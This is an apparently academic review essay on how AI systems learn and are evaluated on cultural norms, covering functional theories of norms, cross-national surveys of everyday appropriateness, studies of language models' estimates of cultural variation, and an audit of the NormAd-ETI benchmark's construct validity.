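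The system of norms and enforcement serves this function as a whole, so the function doesn't imply any particular rule about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reject the idea of building a particular community's norms into the machine. They consider this as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends too much on context. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, breaking the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients think it is sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods. They want machines that can predict how people's normative structure, "whatever its content", applies in each case.

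The machine's decisions still depend on the community, even though its design no longer does. In the example, the worker avoids the vase when she concludes that "the community will sanction breaking it", and the robot would have to make the same prediction about some actual community. If the hospital's staff and its patients disagree about the vase, the robot would also have to decide whose reaction counts. The robot does need different evidence, because it has to predict what people will punish, which may differ from the rules they recite.

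Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that robots of this kind are no longer the obvious design. A language model can already infer that a sweet wrapper is less likely to belong to someone than a phone is, and a user can simply tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. This correction is fair for common sense that appears throughout the training text. It helps less with a custom that mostly travellers write about, because the model then relies on the kind of remarks that critics of norm datasets distrust.

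Leibo and colleagues also offer an exact definition. A behaviour is normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The definition has three parts:

- A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. Suppose someone's memories of people greeting each other with "hello" all changed to "duck duck duck". If she then greeted people that way too, her greeting was a convention.
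- Sanctions are words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. They can influence people who only hear about them, for example through gossip.
- A generic pattern extends across a society and governs how strangers treat one another. A single family's rule about washing hands after coming home is too narrow to count.

In the drain example, helping is normative if people across the town disapprove of shirkers and do so because that is how people there react. The definition does not require a clear drain to benefit anyone. Leibo and colleagues argue that norms often prevent conflict and help groups to flourish, but that the same mechanism can stabilise bad behaviour. So cooperation is part of their explanation of norms, but their definition depends on enforcement. The definition replaces testimony about rules with patterns of approval and disapproval, but it still depends on a population,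 because a pattern is conventional only among the people who reproduce it.

Defining norms by what they do for cooperation has an advantage over collecting written rules. Some norms are implicit, in that people agree about particular violations but have no standard way of stating the rule. One example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. A dataset of rules of thumb would miss such a norm or state it with false precision, but an observer could see people step back when someone stands too close.

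The observer has to be able to recognise a sanction, however. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. Her hosts repeatedly warned her against displaying emotion in public, but she misunderstood the warnings, and they had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood. Which acts express disapproval depends on local convention, so an outsider who wants to avoid relying on insiders' accounts of their norms may still need their help to interpret what she observes.

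Researchers can also ask about sanctions directly. In a study that Leibo and colleagues cite, Mathew and Boyd told Turkana herders in Kenya stories about warriors who failed to contribute in a fight. The herders more often endorsed sanctions, such as criticizing the warrior or refusing to lend him an animal, when he was a coward than when he was merely unskilled. The comparison separates the norm from the outcome, because both warriors let their side down but only the coward broke a rule. The evidence is still testimony about what the herders would do, but they didn't have to describe what the Turkana are like.

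### A learner that watches what others do

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) also leaves out sanctions. Its simulated agents gain rewards by eating apples, which grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and cleaning the river takes effort. Experienced agents follow norms such as staying away from apples in other agents' territory. A newcomer has to infer these norms from how the others behave, assuming that everyone follows the same ones.

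The newcomer looks for behaviour that self-interest alone would not explain. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new odds that a norm holds = old odds × (probability of the observed conduct if it holds ÷ probability if it does not)

Suppose the newcomer starts out 5% confident that the rule about territory holds. An agent then walks past an apple on someone else's land, which would happen 90% of the time if the rule held and 30% of the time if it did not. Each such observation triples the odds that the rule holds, so six of them raise the newcomer's confidence to about 97%.

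In the experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. When five norms were in force, it learned 83% of them on average. Comparable programs that learn by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the newcomer accepted were real, so it ended up with roughly four correct norms and nine false ones.

Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of other rules, and others came from accidental regularities. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that nobody moved about when it was more than 55% dirty, and newcomers concluded that moving then was forbidden, which is the tipping problem again. Newcomers could also miss a real norm. One norm obliged farmers to pay cleaners in apples, but the farmers had to run after the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in that norm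 was only 0.4. An annotator from that world could have corrected both mistakes in a sentence.

The norms were good for cooperation, since the agents collected more apples and lost fewer fields with norms in force. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had chosen those norms. When three agents started without any, they converged on a shared set of norms, many of which had no useful function. A learning agent counts any candidate rule that the others appear to follow as a norm. The definition therefore still refers to a particular group of agents, but it relies on their observed compliance instead of their testimony.

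### Cooperative behaviour in 60 societies

If functions don't determine the details of norms, they might still determine what people value in general. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory of this kind, according to which morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. From work on evolution and game theory they derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

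- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting prior possession

They predicted that people in every culture would regard all seven as good. To test this, they searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages that showed whether people considered each behaviour morally good or bad. They drew on more than 600 sources, according to Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*.

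Every moral judgement of the seven behaviours in the records was positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared equally often across the regions of the world. The missing cases were gaps in the records, not condemnations of cooperation. A gap could mean that people in that society didn't care about the behaviour, or that the ethnographer didn't write about it.

This is the best evidence that the functional approach can identify values without starting from any one country's account of itself, because the seven behaviours were derived from theory before anyone opened the records. But the records are descriptions of communities, written for readers elsewhere by ethnographers who spent time with people and listened to what they said about right and wrong. If informants overstated how much they valued generosity, the study would count the overstatement as a positive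 judgement. Curry and colleagues tested whether people are recorded as approving of cooperation, not whether they approve of it in practice or whether that approval makes them cooperate.

Supporters can reply that the records cover very different societies, so ethnographers and informants would be unlikely to err in the same direction every time. This is some reason to doubt that individual errors produced the result, but it is less convincing against a bias that most people share, such as a wish to appear loyal and fair to a visitor.

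The theory is also hard to refute in one respect. Curry and colleagues allow that people will condemn cooperation when it undermines some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. This exception is sensible, but researchers could often explain away an apparent counterexample by finding a larger form of cooperation. To prevent this, they need a rule, set beforehand, for deciding which form of cooperation is larger.

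The main limitation for norm datasets is that the seven behaviours are so general. Curry and colleagues list "adopting local conventions" as a way of helping one's group. An Egyptian guest who leaves some food and a Cypriot guest who finishes everything are both adopting local conventions. The theory can explain why people approve of each guest, but information about the conventions themselves has to come from another source.

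### Harmful norms and invented functions

Some rules that people enforce do little for cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and it reports Bicchieri's point that inefficiency is not enough to end a norm. If every entry in a dataset has to benefit cooperation, the builder must leave out a rule that keeps women from certain jobs, although a woman who breaks it will suffer for it. If a rule only has to benefit somebody, the builder can include this one, but the definition then excludes very little.

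In *Evaluating Bad Norms*, Thrasher (2018) examines why people accept norms of revenge, honour killing and female genital mutilation as authoritative, and how to judge such norms without merely applying the standards of one's own society. After rejecting several standards, he proposes a "comparative-functional" analysis, which uses the functions of norms to evaluate them. He says this analysis is testable and can sort better norms from worse ones.

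Revenge shows why it matters to compare customs. Curry and colleagues treat it as a form of reciprocity, and they cite an earlier survey in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it. Fear of revenge may well deter attacks, but a custom of paying compensation to the victim's family could deter them too, with fewer deaths. Someone who asked only whether revenge has a function would approve of it, but would prefer compensation after comparing the two. The comparison requires knowing which customs people in a place actually enforce, so it can help evaluate the entries in a dataset but not collect them.

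A more basic worry is that a clever person can invent a function for almost any norm. Leaving food on the plate may show the host that she has provided enough, feed the people who cooked the meal, discourage greed in hard times, or let a family display its wealth. All four explanations are plausible, and nothing in the Cultural Atlas' list of rules favours the last three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even when a norm serves a goal, this is usually not why it emerged.

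Ullmann-Margalit's own theory is open to this criticism. Sunstein's review in The New Rambler explains that she offers "rational reconstruction", a plausible account of how a practice might have arisen, without historical or other empirical evidence. She called her book "an essay in speculative sociology". Piper is unsure what its main thesis is, because in some places Ullmann-Margalit seems only to observe that certain norms correlate with certain problems. A correlation wouldn't show that the norms exist because they solve those problems. Sunstein also insists on separating a norm's function from its cause.

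The best defence is to make functional claims specific enough to fail. If leaving food on the plate is a message to the host, the custom should be weaker where guests serve themselves. If the leftovers feed the cooks, it should be stronger in homes with servants. The economist George Akerlof's account of sharecropping, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is this specific. Landlords share the crop because workers on a fixed wage have no reason to do more than the minimum, even though a landlord is richer and could better bear the risk of a bad harvest alone. If landlords who could easily supervise their workers shared the crop just as often, that would count against the explanation. Norm datasets rarely contain the information needed for such tests. An entry about leaving food on the plate in Egypt, for example, doesn't record whether the guests served themselves.

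### Rules with no direct benefit

The customs of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, are hard to explain by their function. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and keep their arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used only nine of the arrows. One man makes his arrows much longer than the others do and decorates them with bright feathers. The rest of the village mocks him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with them.

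*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) uses this example to introduce what it calls silly rules. A rule is important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't. The paper emphasises that such rules are not silly to the people who follow them. Among the Awá, bright feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors. An observer who recorded only the useful steps in making an arrow would miss these rules, but the mockery shows that they exist.

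They argue that silly rules show people whether others are still willing to enforce rules in general. In their model, each interaction involves a possible victim, a bystander and someone who may break a rule. Some members of the group always punish violations when they are bystanders, and others never do. The potential rule-breaker obeys if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers, ignoring the small amount that punishers lose by signalling their readiness to punish.

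Members don't know the true proportion, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. They can leave at any time. Silly rules create extra interactions without replacing any important ones. If 90% of interactions concern silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for every important interaction instead of one, and her only added burden is the signaling in the nine extra interactions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each of three situations:

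- In the first, 60% of members were punishers, and everyone was confident of this, as if they had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules were then a pure cost. As signalling became more expensive, groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often.
- In the second, the proportion was still 60%, but members had lost their confidence and held beliefs worth only two observations. One passive bystander lowers such a member's estimate from 60% to 40%, compared with 59% for a confident member. When signals were cheap, silly rules helped. About 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived.
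- In the third, members were equally unsure, but only 40% were punishers, so they were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count as an advantage.

This neatly answers the objection that many customs are useless, but the model assumes that anyone who punishes a breach of a silly rule also punishes a breach of an important one. If people in some village mock odd feathers but ignore theft, nobody can tell from the mockery whether property is safe. The simulation shows what would follow if enforcement worked as assumed, but it provides no evidence that it does among the Awá or anyone else.

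The functional view also risks becoming impossible to refute, since it now assigns a function even to rules that have no direct one. But the model makes some predictions that could prove false. Silly rules should take little effort to follow and enforce, and they should matter most when people are unsure of one another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect important rules to differ between places only for some cause, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none. If they are right, a collection that favours distinctive customs will contain a disproportionate number of silly rules.

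They argue, less convincingly, that an AI system that can't follow every rule should compromise on the silly ones and keep the important ones. By their definition, however, the Egyptian rule against offering pork to Muslims is as silly as the one about the plate, because breaking either has no direct material effect on anyone. A system that ranked rules by their direct benefits would put both at the bottom and would have to learn from Egyptians that offering pork gives far more offence.

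## Do the accounts match how people in each society judge behaviour?

Researchers can measure how offensive an act is in Egypt by asking many people in Egypt, Cyprus and elsewhere how appropriate that same act is, without asking anyone to describe Egyptians. Participants don't have to identify what is distinctive about their country, and their answers show degrees of approval, which a label such as "not acceptable" leaves out.

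### The same 150 scenarios in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating, kissing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies each rated a random selection of the 150 scenarios on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". The researchers coded the answers from −2.5 to 2.5 and averaged them for each scenario in each society, with a median of 54 ratings per average.

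People in different societies mostly rated the same scenarios as appropriate, and norms varied far more between situations than between societies. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad will usually find ordinary acts about as acceptable there as at home. A dataset that selects distinctive customs leaves out this similarity.

But the list of scenarios also favours finding similarity between societies. The organisers chose behaviours that people everywhere know, and asked local collaborators to report any that were irrelevant in their society. The list includes eating in a restaurant, for example, but not leaving some of the food. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the customs that etiquette guides mostly describe.

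People in societies that put care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive overall, especially about behaviour considered vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that inconveniences others. Norms also change slowly. The team compared 12 of the behaviours in 22 societies with a survey from 2000 to 2003 and found only small shifts, though crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies and flirting less acceptable in most. This is mildly reassuring about the Cultural Atlas, since a migrant who left twenty years ago would still be roughly right about such behaviour.

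The survey's main weakness is its samples. The local teams recruited whoever they could reach by email, social media or through survey companies. At least 55% of participants were students, 23.5% were not, and the rest didn't say. Participants were 27 on average. Only 15,599 people passed an attention check, though the main results held when the researchers excluded everyone else. The survey also has gaps where norms are probably strict. To comply with local ethics reviews, the teams in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait left out the questions about kissing, and the team in Kuwait also left out those about flirting.

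Two checks suggest that the samples are still useful for comparing societies. First, the samples' averages for belief in God correlated at 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys, and their averages for attitudes to abortion, divorce and homosexuality correlated at 0.73. Second, students' average ratings of everyday behaviour were almost identical to those of the full samples. Neither check shows that farmers or pensioners would judge behaviour as the participants did.

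The rating scale may also distort the measured differences between societies. The reference-group effect could make them too small. If people in some societies prefer the ends of a scale, the measured differences may be too large.

### What four language models estimated

Three members of the survey team, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, then tested whether language models could reproduce these differences, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They gave each model a society and a scenario and asked it to estimate the average rating that people there would give. They asked every question five times and averaged the answers. They based two predictions on results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and registered them publicly before testing GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

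They measured separately how large the estimated differences between societies were and whether the model identified the right societies as strict or permissive. Suppose the survey averages for arguing at a party are −1 in X, 0 in Y and 1 in Z. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5 puts the societies in the right order and has a correlation of 1 with the survey, but its spread is half the survey's. A model that estimates 1, 0 and −1 has the right spread, but its correlation is −1 because it swaps X and Z.

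| Model | Spread of estimates ÷ spread in survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

All four models estimated differences less than half as large as those in the survey, which confirmed one of the predictions. Small samples add noise to the survey averages, which inflates their spread, but correcting for this raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The models also poorly identified which societies were strict about a given scenario. Depending on the model, the correlation with the survey was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of scenarios.

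Models do much better within a single country. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used ratings of 555 scenarios by 555 Americans and found that models predicted the average ratings more accurately than individual people did. The two results are compatible because people's judgements depend more on the situation than on the society. A model that has learned that people laugh at parties and not at funerals will get most scenarios roughly right in any country, even if it has learned nothing about how countries differ.

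### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The correlations behind this average differ widely between behaviours. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.62 with the survey for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of behaviours was very similar for the other three models.

The survey team asked some participants what someone who disapproves of a behaviour would consider its main problem. The models did better on behaviours for which participants more often chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense". This was the other prediction Eriksson and colleagues had registered, and it held for all three later models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.54 after the researchers allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario. They suggest that people write more openly about differences in what counts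 as vulgar, so the models have more text to learn from. They call this provisional because there were only 15 behaviours.

Another explanation is that estimating ratings of kissing requires less local knowledge. Permissiveness about vulgar behaviour correlates with a society's general moral outlook, so a model could estimate these ratings fairly well based only on how religious or traditional each society is. That information would not be enough to estimate ratings of reading a newspaper on a bus.

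The models were somewhat more accurate about richer and more developed societies. In the survey results, more developed societies tended to have more typical norms, and their average ratings varied more from scenario to scenario. Once the researchers accounted for these two differences, most, and sometimes all, of the gap in accuracy disappeared.

### Other ways of asking

English prompts might fail to elicit what a model has learned from text in other languages, so the team repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the local surveys. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated differences between societies grew but remained too small. The larger differences were not always more accurate. When the team asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, the extra variation matched the survey better in two of the four models.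 Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a useful test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire but gave different ratings. None of the models reproduced the difference, in English or in Arabic.

Rewording the prompt had little effect. The estimated differences were still too small when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, or used a scale from 0 to 100. The survey's participants were young, while the prompt asked about "people" in general, but this mismatch did not explain the errors either. Asking GPT-5 about university students instead raised the correlation with students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

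The team also asked for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to those the same model gave for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But they were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. The survey answers from between 3 and 23 other societies were a better match. By default, these models seem to use their own, somewhat inaccurate picture of America.

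### Do the models exaggerate?

The 2026 study tested language models, not datasets, so it cannot show whether an entry in the Cultural Atlas or CultureBank is accurate. It does test a simple version of the stereotype view. If language models had absorbed exaggerated accounts of how societies differ, of the kind Bordalo and his co-authors predict, they should have overestimated the differences, but their estimates were less than half the measured size.

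Within each society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than the survey averages did, so caution about giving extreme ratings does not alone explain the small estimates. Eriksson and colleagues could not determine whether the models lack information about particular societies or the prompts failed to bring it out.

However, the size of the differences is only half of the matter. A forecaster who knows little about a subject should make cautious forecasts that stay close to the average. The figures in the table show roughly whether the models were cautious enough:

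measured difference per point of estimated difference ≈ correlation ÷ ratio of spreads

For GPT-5 this is 0.27 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.55. When GPT-5 estimated that a society was one point more permissive than average about a scenario, the survey difference was typically only about half a point. The values for the other models range from 0.49 to 0.70. So the models' estimates varied too little between societies overall, but the particular differences they predicted were typically too large. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over all the scenarios. Random variation in a model's answers would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove stereotyping. But it means that small differences between a model's estimates don't rule out exaggeration.

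The list of scenarios also limits the test, because it includes behaviours that hardly anyone has national stereotypes about, such as reading newspapers in parks. The models were much better at identifying the strict societies for behaviour that people do compare across societies, such as kissing. If they learned this from text, what people write about such behaviour must be partly accurate, which gives some support to dataset builders who collect written accounts. It also suggests that those accounts will be least useful for ordinary behaviour that nobody thinks worth mentioning.

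### When people misjudge one another

A dataset entry can also be correct in one sense but disagree with a survey of people's own judgements. The landlords in Oregon were an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one opinion but believe that most others hold the opposite. Experiments in Saudi Arabia show how misjudging other people's opinions affects behaviour. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives took a job.

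The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had not been told the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The increase came from the men who had underestimated support, whose rate rose from 21% to 34%. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said that their wives had since applied for a job outside the home,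 compared with 6% of the others. Only 9% of the informed men had wives with such a job, compared with 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 married men. Some men saw a list of political statements, and others saw the same list plus the statement about women working. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share of men who supported the extra statement. That estimate was 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked openly.

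The men's error was not always large enough to meet the definition of pluralistic ignorance. Their average guess was 63%, so the typical man thought most of the others in the room agreed with him. But in the follow-up calls, men who had not been told the true figure guessed that only 44% of people in their neighbourhood supported women working. An annotator's answer to "would most people here object?" could therefore depend on which people he has in mind.

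The results also vary by topic. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students in Riyadh that largely reproduced the underestimation, but the pattern differed markedly for questions about how women's work affects the family.

Suppose a dataset contains the entry "In Saudi Arabia, men disapprove when a wife works outside the home". This would be wrong as a report of young married men's own opinions, but partly right as a report of what many of them expected other men to think. That expectation influenced what they did, since some of them acted differently after the experiment changed only their beliefs about other men's opinions. For those men, the shared error helped keep the norm in place, which is consistent with Bicchieri's account. A survey that asked only about private opinions would have missed that norm.

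The Global Study would probably have missed it too, because its participants rated how appropriate a behaviour is, which doesn't separate what they would mind themselves from what they think others would mind. If a dataset entry doesn't match such ratings, the entry could be a stereotype, or people in the country could be misjudging what others would mind.

In another national Saudi survey, men who often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives had fairly accurate beliefs about what others thought, while those who rarely discussed it were far off. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an insider's report of local opinion is least reliable on subjects that people avoid discussing.

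### People judging scenarios taken from the datasets

No published study seems to have compared entries from the Cultural Atlas, NormAd-ETI or CultureBank with survey ratings from the same countries. NormAd-ETI's own check with nine students covered 36 stories. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) comes closest to a larger test. It turned entries from NormAd-ETI and the Wikipedia-based CultureAtlas into dilemmas, each a choice between the custom and an alternative written by GPT-4o. In one, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, as the custom requires, or leave some food on the plate to signal satisfaction.

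The researchers recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who gave 4,098 judgements on 63 such scenarios. For each, participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to depart from a custom than they thought was socially appropriate, while South Africans and Americans were less willing. These gaps were modest, but they are further evidence that what people would do can differ from what they consider appropriate.

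People agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that people see more variety within their own group than in others. If that is right, outsiders agree more because they know less about the country, so their agreement isn't evidence that insiders agree.

The study doesn't show how often the datasets are correct, though. Participants had to choose between following a custom and satisfying a personal preference, and someone can approve of a custom but still want to eat while the food is hot. Borah and colleagues also didn't set out to test the entries against the participants' answers, and they say explicitly that those answers are not a standard of cultural correctness.

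### A direct comparison

Rao and colleagues call the Cultural Atlas a proxy, which they chose mainly because its profiles go through several stages of validation. Researchers could test how good a proxy it is by turning dataset entries into survey questions. This would take a new survey, because the scenarios in the Global Study overlap too little with etiquette guides. NormAd-ETI's stories would suit it well because they mention no country. People in Egypt, Cyprus and Japan could all read about Michael's empty plate and rate what he did.

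*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) counts 1,818 stories with a "Yes" or "No" label, and only these would be useful. Having 100 people in each of 20 countries rate a sample of 100 stories would require 200,000 ratings. That is about a quarter of the 833,930 that the Global Study collected, although a story takes longer to read than a phrase like "argue at a party".

The simplest analysis would correlate the labels with the ratings within each country, to see whether Egyptians, for example, rate the "Yes" stories higher than the "No" stories. But some of the conduct in the "No" stories may be rude everywhere, so a dataset could pass this test without containing anything specific to Egypt. The researchers should also check whether Egyptians rate a story differently from people elsewhere, and in the direction the label implies. Dataset builders tend to rely on opinion to decide whether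 a norm is specific to a culture. Annotators for *ScopeBench* (2026), for example, judged whether it was reasonable to label a norm "Universal" or "Culturally Specific". Ratings from many countries would measure how specific each norm is.

The two analyses could lead to different conclusions about the same entry. Suppose Egyptians rate Michael's empty plate 0.4 on average on the Global Study's scale, and people elsewhere rate it 1.6. The Atlas would be right that the custom is more important in Egypt, but the gold label "No" would still be wrong, because Egyptians on average find the empty plate acceptable.

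Many CultureBank entries describe what people do, so researchers would have to ask how common each behaviour is as well as how appropriate it is. They could then correlate the answers with CultureBank's agreement scores.

For every country, the researchers should publish the full distribution of answers, broken down by age, region and religion where the samples are large enough. An average of 0.4 could mean that nearly everyone is mildly tolerant or that half the country minds a great deal and the other half doesn't mind at all, a difference that would matter to a visitor.

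Ratings alone would still not separate a norm from a stereotype, so the survey should also ask Egyptians to predict how other Egyptians will answer, and ask foreigners to do the same. The invented figures below show the share of people in Egypt who mind an empty plate.

| Egyptians' own answers | Egyptians' predictions | Foreigners' predictions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% | A norm that foreigners don't know about |
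| 20% | 20% | 80% | A stereotype that only foreigners believe |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | A false belief that Egyptians share |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a shared false belief could be a self-stereotype that doesn't affect how guests eat, or it could be what keeps a norm in place. Researchers could distinguish the two with the method of the Saudi experiment. They would tell some guests that most hosts don't mind if guests finish their food, and see whether those guests start to do so.

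## What a benchmark score shows

A model that scores high on a benchmark such as NormAd-ETI may know how people in a country judge behaviour. It may instead have learned what the Cultural Atlas and similar sources publish about the country, which may be wrong. Or it may only be good at applying a rule given in the prompt. Deciding among these explanations is a question of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* audits the construct validity of NormAd-ETI.

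### Two decisions behind one answer

To choose between "Yes", "No" and "Neither", a model has to decide whether a norm applies to what the character did (applicability) and, if so, whether the character followed it (conformity). The only question in the prompt is whether the action is acceptable. The prompt doesn't define "Neither", which could mean that the norm doesn't apply or that the case is unclear.

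In the gold labels, Neutral is supposed to mean that the norm doesn't apply, because the builders paired each Neutral story with a rule from a different cultural cluster. In an example from the audit, Maria arrives early for a visit, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The story belongs to Austria, but the country in the prompt is Peru, and the rule is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. The gold label is Neutral because the rule has no bearing on greeting or thanking a host.

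OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got this item right when the prompt included the clothing rule. When the prompt names only Peru, without the rule, the gold label stays the same, but the model has to judge whether Maria's behaviour is acceptable there, and it answered "No". The benchmark counts both "Yes" and "No" as wrong, whether or not Peruvian hosts dislike early guests, so an expert on Peruvian manners who answered the question as asked would also be marked wrong.

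The auditors used a corrected release of 2,615 stories, of which 797 are Neutral. Someone who judged all the non-Neutral stories correctly but never answered "Neither" would score 69.5%.

### Scoring the decisions separately

The auditors then asked about each decision in a question of its own, with two possible answers. They scored the replies with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

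For applicability, sensitivity is the share of Neutral items on which the model answers that the norm doesn't apply, and specificity is the share of the other items on which it answers that the norm does. A perfect model has a J of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0 on average. A model that always answers "it applies" also gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, even though it is right about 69.5% of the stories.

For conformity, the two shares are the percentage of acceptable acts the model accepts and the percentage of violations it rejects. Given only the country, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 96.1% of the acceptable acts and rejected 91.8% of the violations, so its J was about 0.88.

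The table shows the average J over seven models, five of which are small enough to run on a single good computer. It also shows the accuracy of the two strongest models on the original three-way question.

| Context in the prompt | Applicability, mean J | Conformity, mean J | Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0.629 | 0.876 | 92.8% | 89.5% |
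| Country and value | 0.237 | 0.679 | 71.5% | 62.6% |
| Country only | 0.045 | 0.534 | 65.3% | 55.9% |

Applicability scores fall almost to chance when the model is given only the country. This drop reflects the question more than the models, because the prompt no longer contains the rule whose relevance they are supposed to judge. Conformity scores also fall but stay well above chance.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% overall because it got none of the Neutral items right and about 94% of the others, so the score doesn't show mediocre knowledge of the 75 countries. GPT-5.6 Luna got about 80% of the non-Neutral items right, and most of its mistakes were violations that it accepted. In the 22 stories where someone breaks a rule about gifts in a Latin American country, Luna accepted 19 of the violations and Gemini accepted one.

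In 2024, Rao and colleagues reported that accuracy fell below 60% when models had only the country and the value. They suggested that models did badly on violations and Neutral stories because they tend to agree with whatever a story presents. That may well explain Luna's mistakes about gifts. It isn't needed to explain the mistakes on Neutral items in the country-only test, because a model less inclined to agree still wouldn't know the missing rule.

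Defining "Neither" helps only partly. In the audit, adding a sentence saying that "Neither" means the norm doesn't apply raised the average share of Neutral items that models got right from 47% to 80% when they could see the rule, but only from 5% to 17% when they were given just the country. It also made them worse at the other items. With the rule visible, a vague sentence that didn't define "Neither" still raised the share to 66%, so some of the improvement came from reminding models that they could answer "Neither".

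Separate questions don't fully solve the problem for small models either. A rule applies to a story whether the character follows it or breaks it, so a model should answer "it doesn't apply" equally often in both cases. When the rule was visible, the five small models gave this answer 37.8 percentage points more often when the character had broken the rule. They seem to have partly treated "this is bad behaviour" as "this rule is irrelevant". The two strong models showed no such gap. Asking the small model Gemma-4B to write out its reasons first reduced its gap from 56.0 to 15.2 points, though the two runs also used slightly different software.

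### What a country's name adds

Part of Gemini's 94% on the stories with a "Yes" or "No" label may come from rejecting conduct that is rude nearly everywhere, which requires no knowledge of the Cultural Atlas. Researchers have to leave out the country's name to find out how much it contributes to the score.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CultureLens. A language model extracted norms from the Cultural Atlas profiles of 75 countries and turned them into 9,261 situations, each with two possible responses. In one situation, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. According to the Atlas, the host should set it aside to open later. The benchmark's builders made up the contradictory norm that people open gifts immediately.

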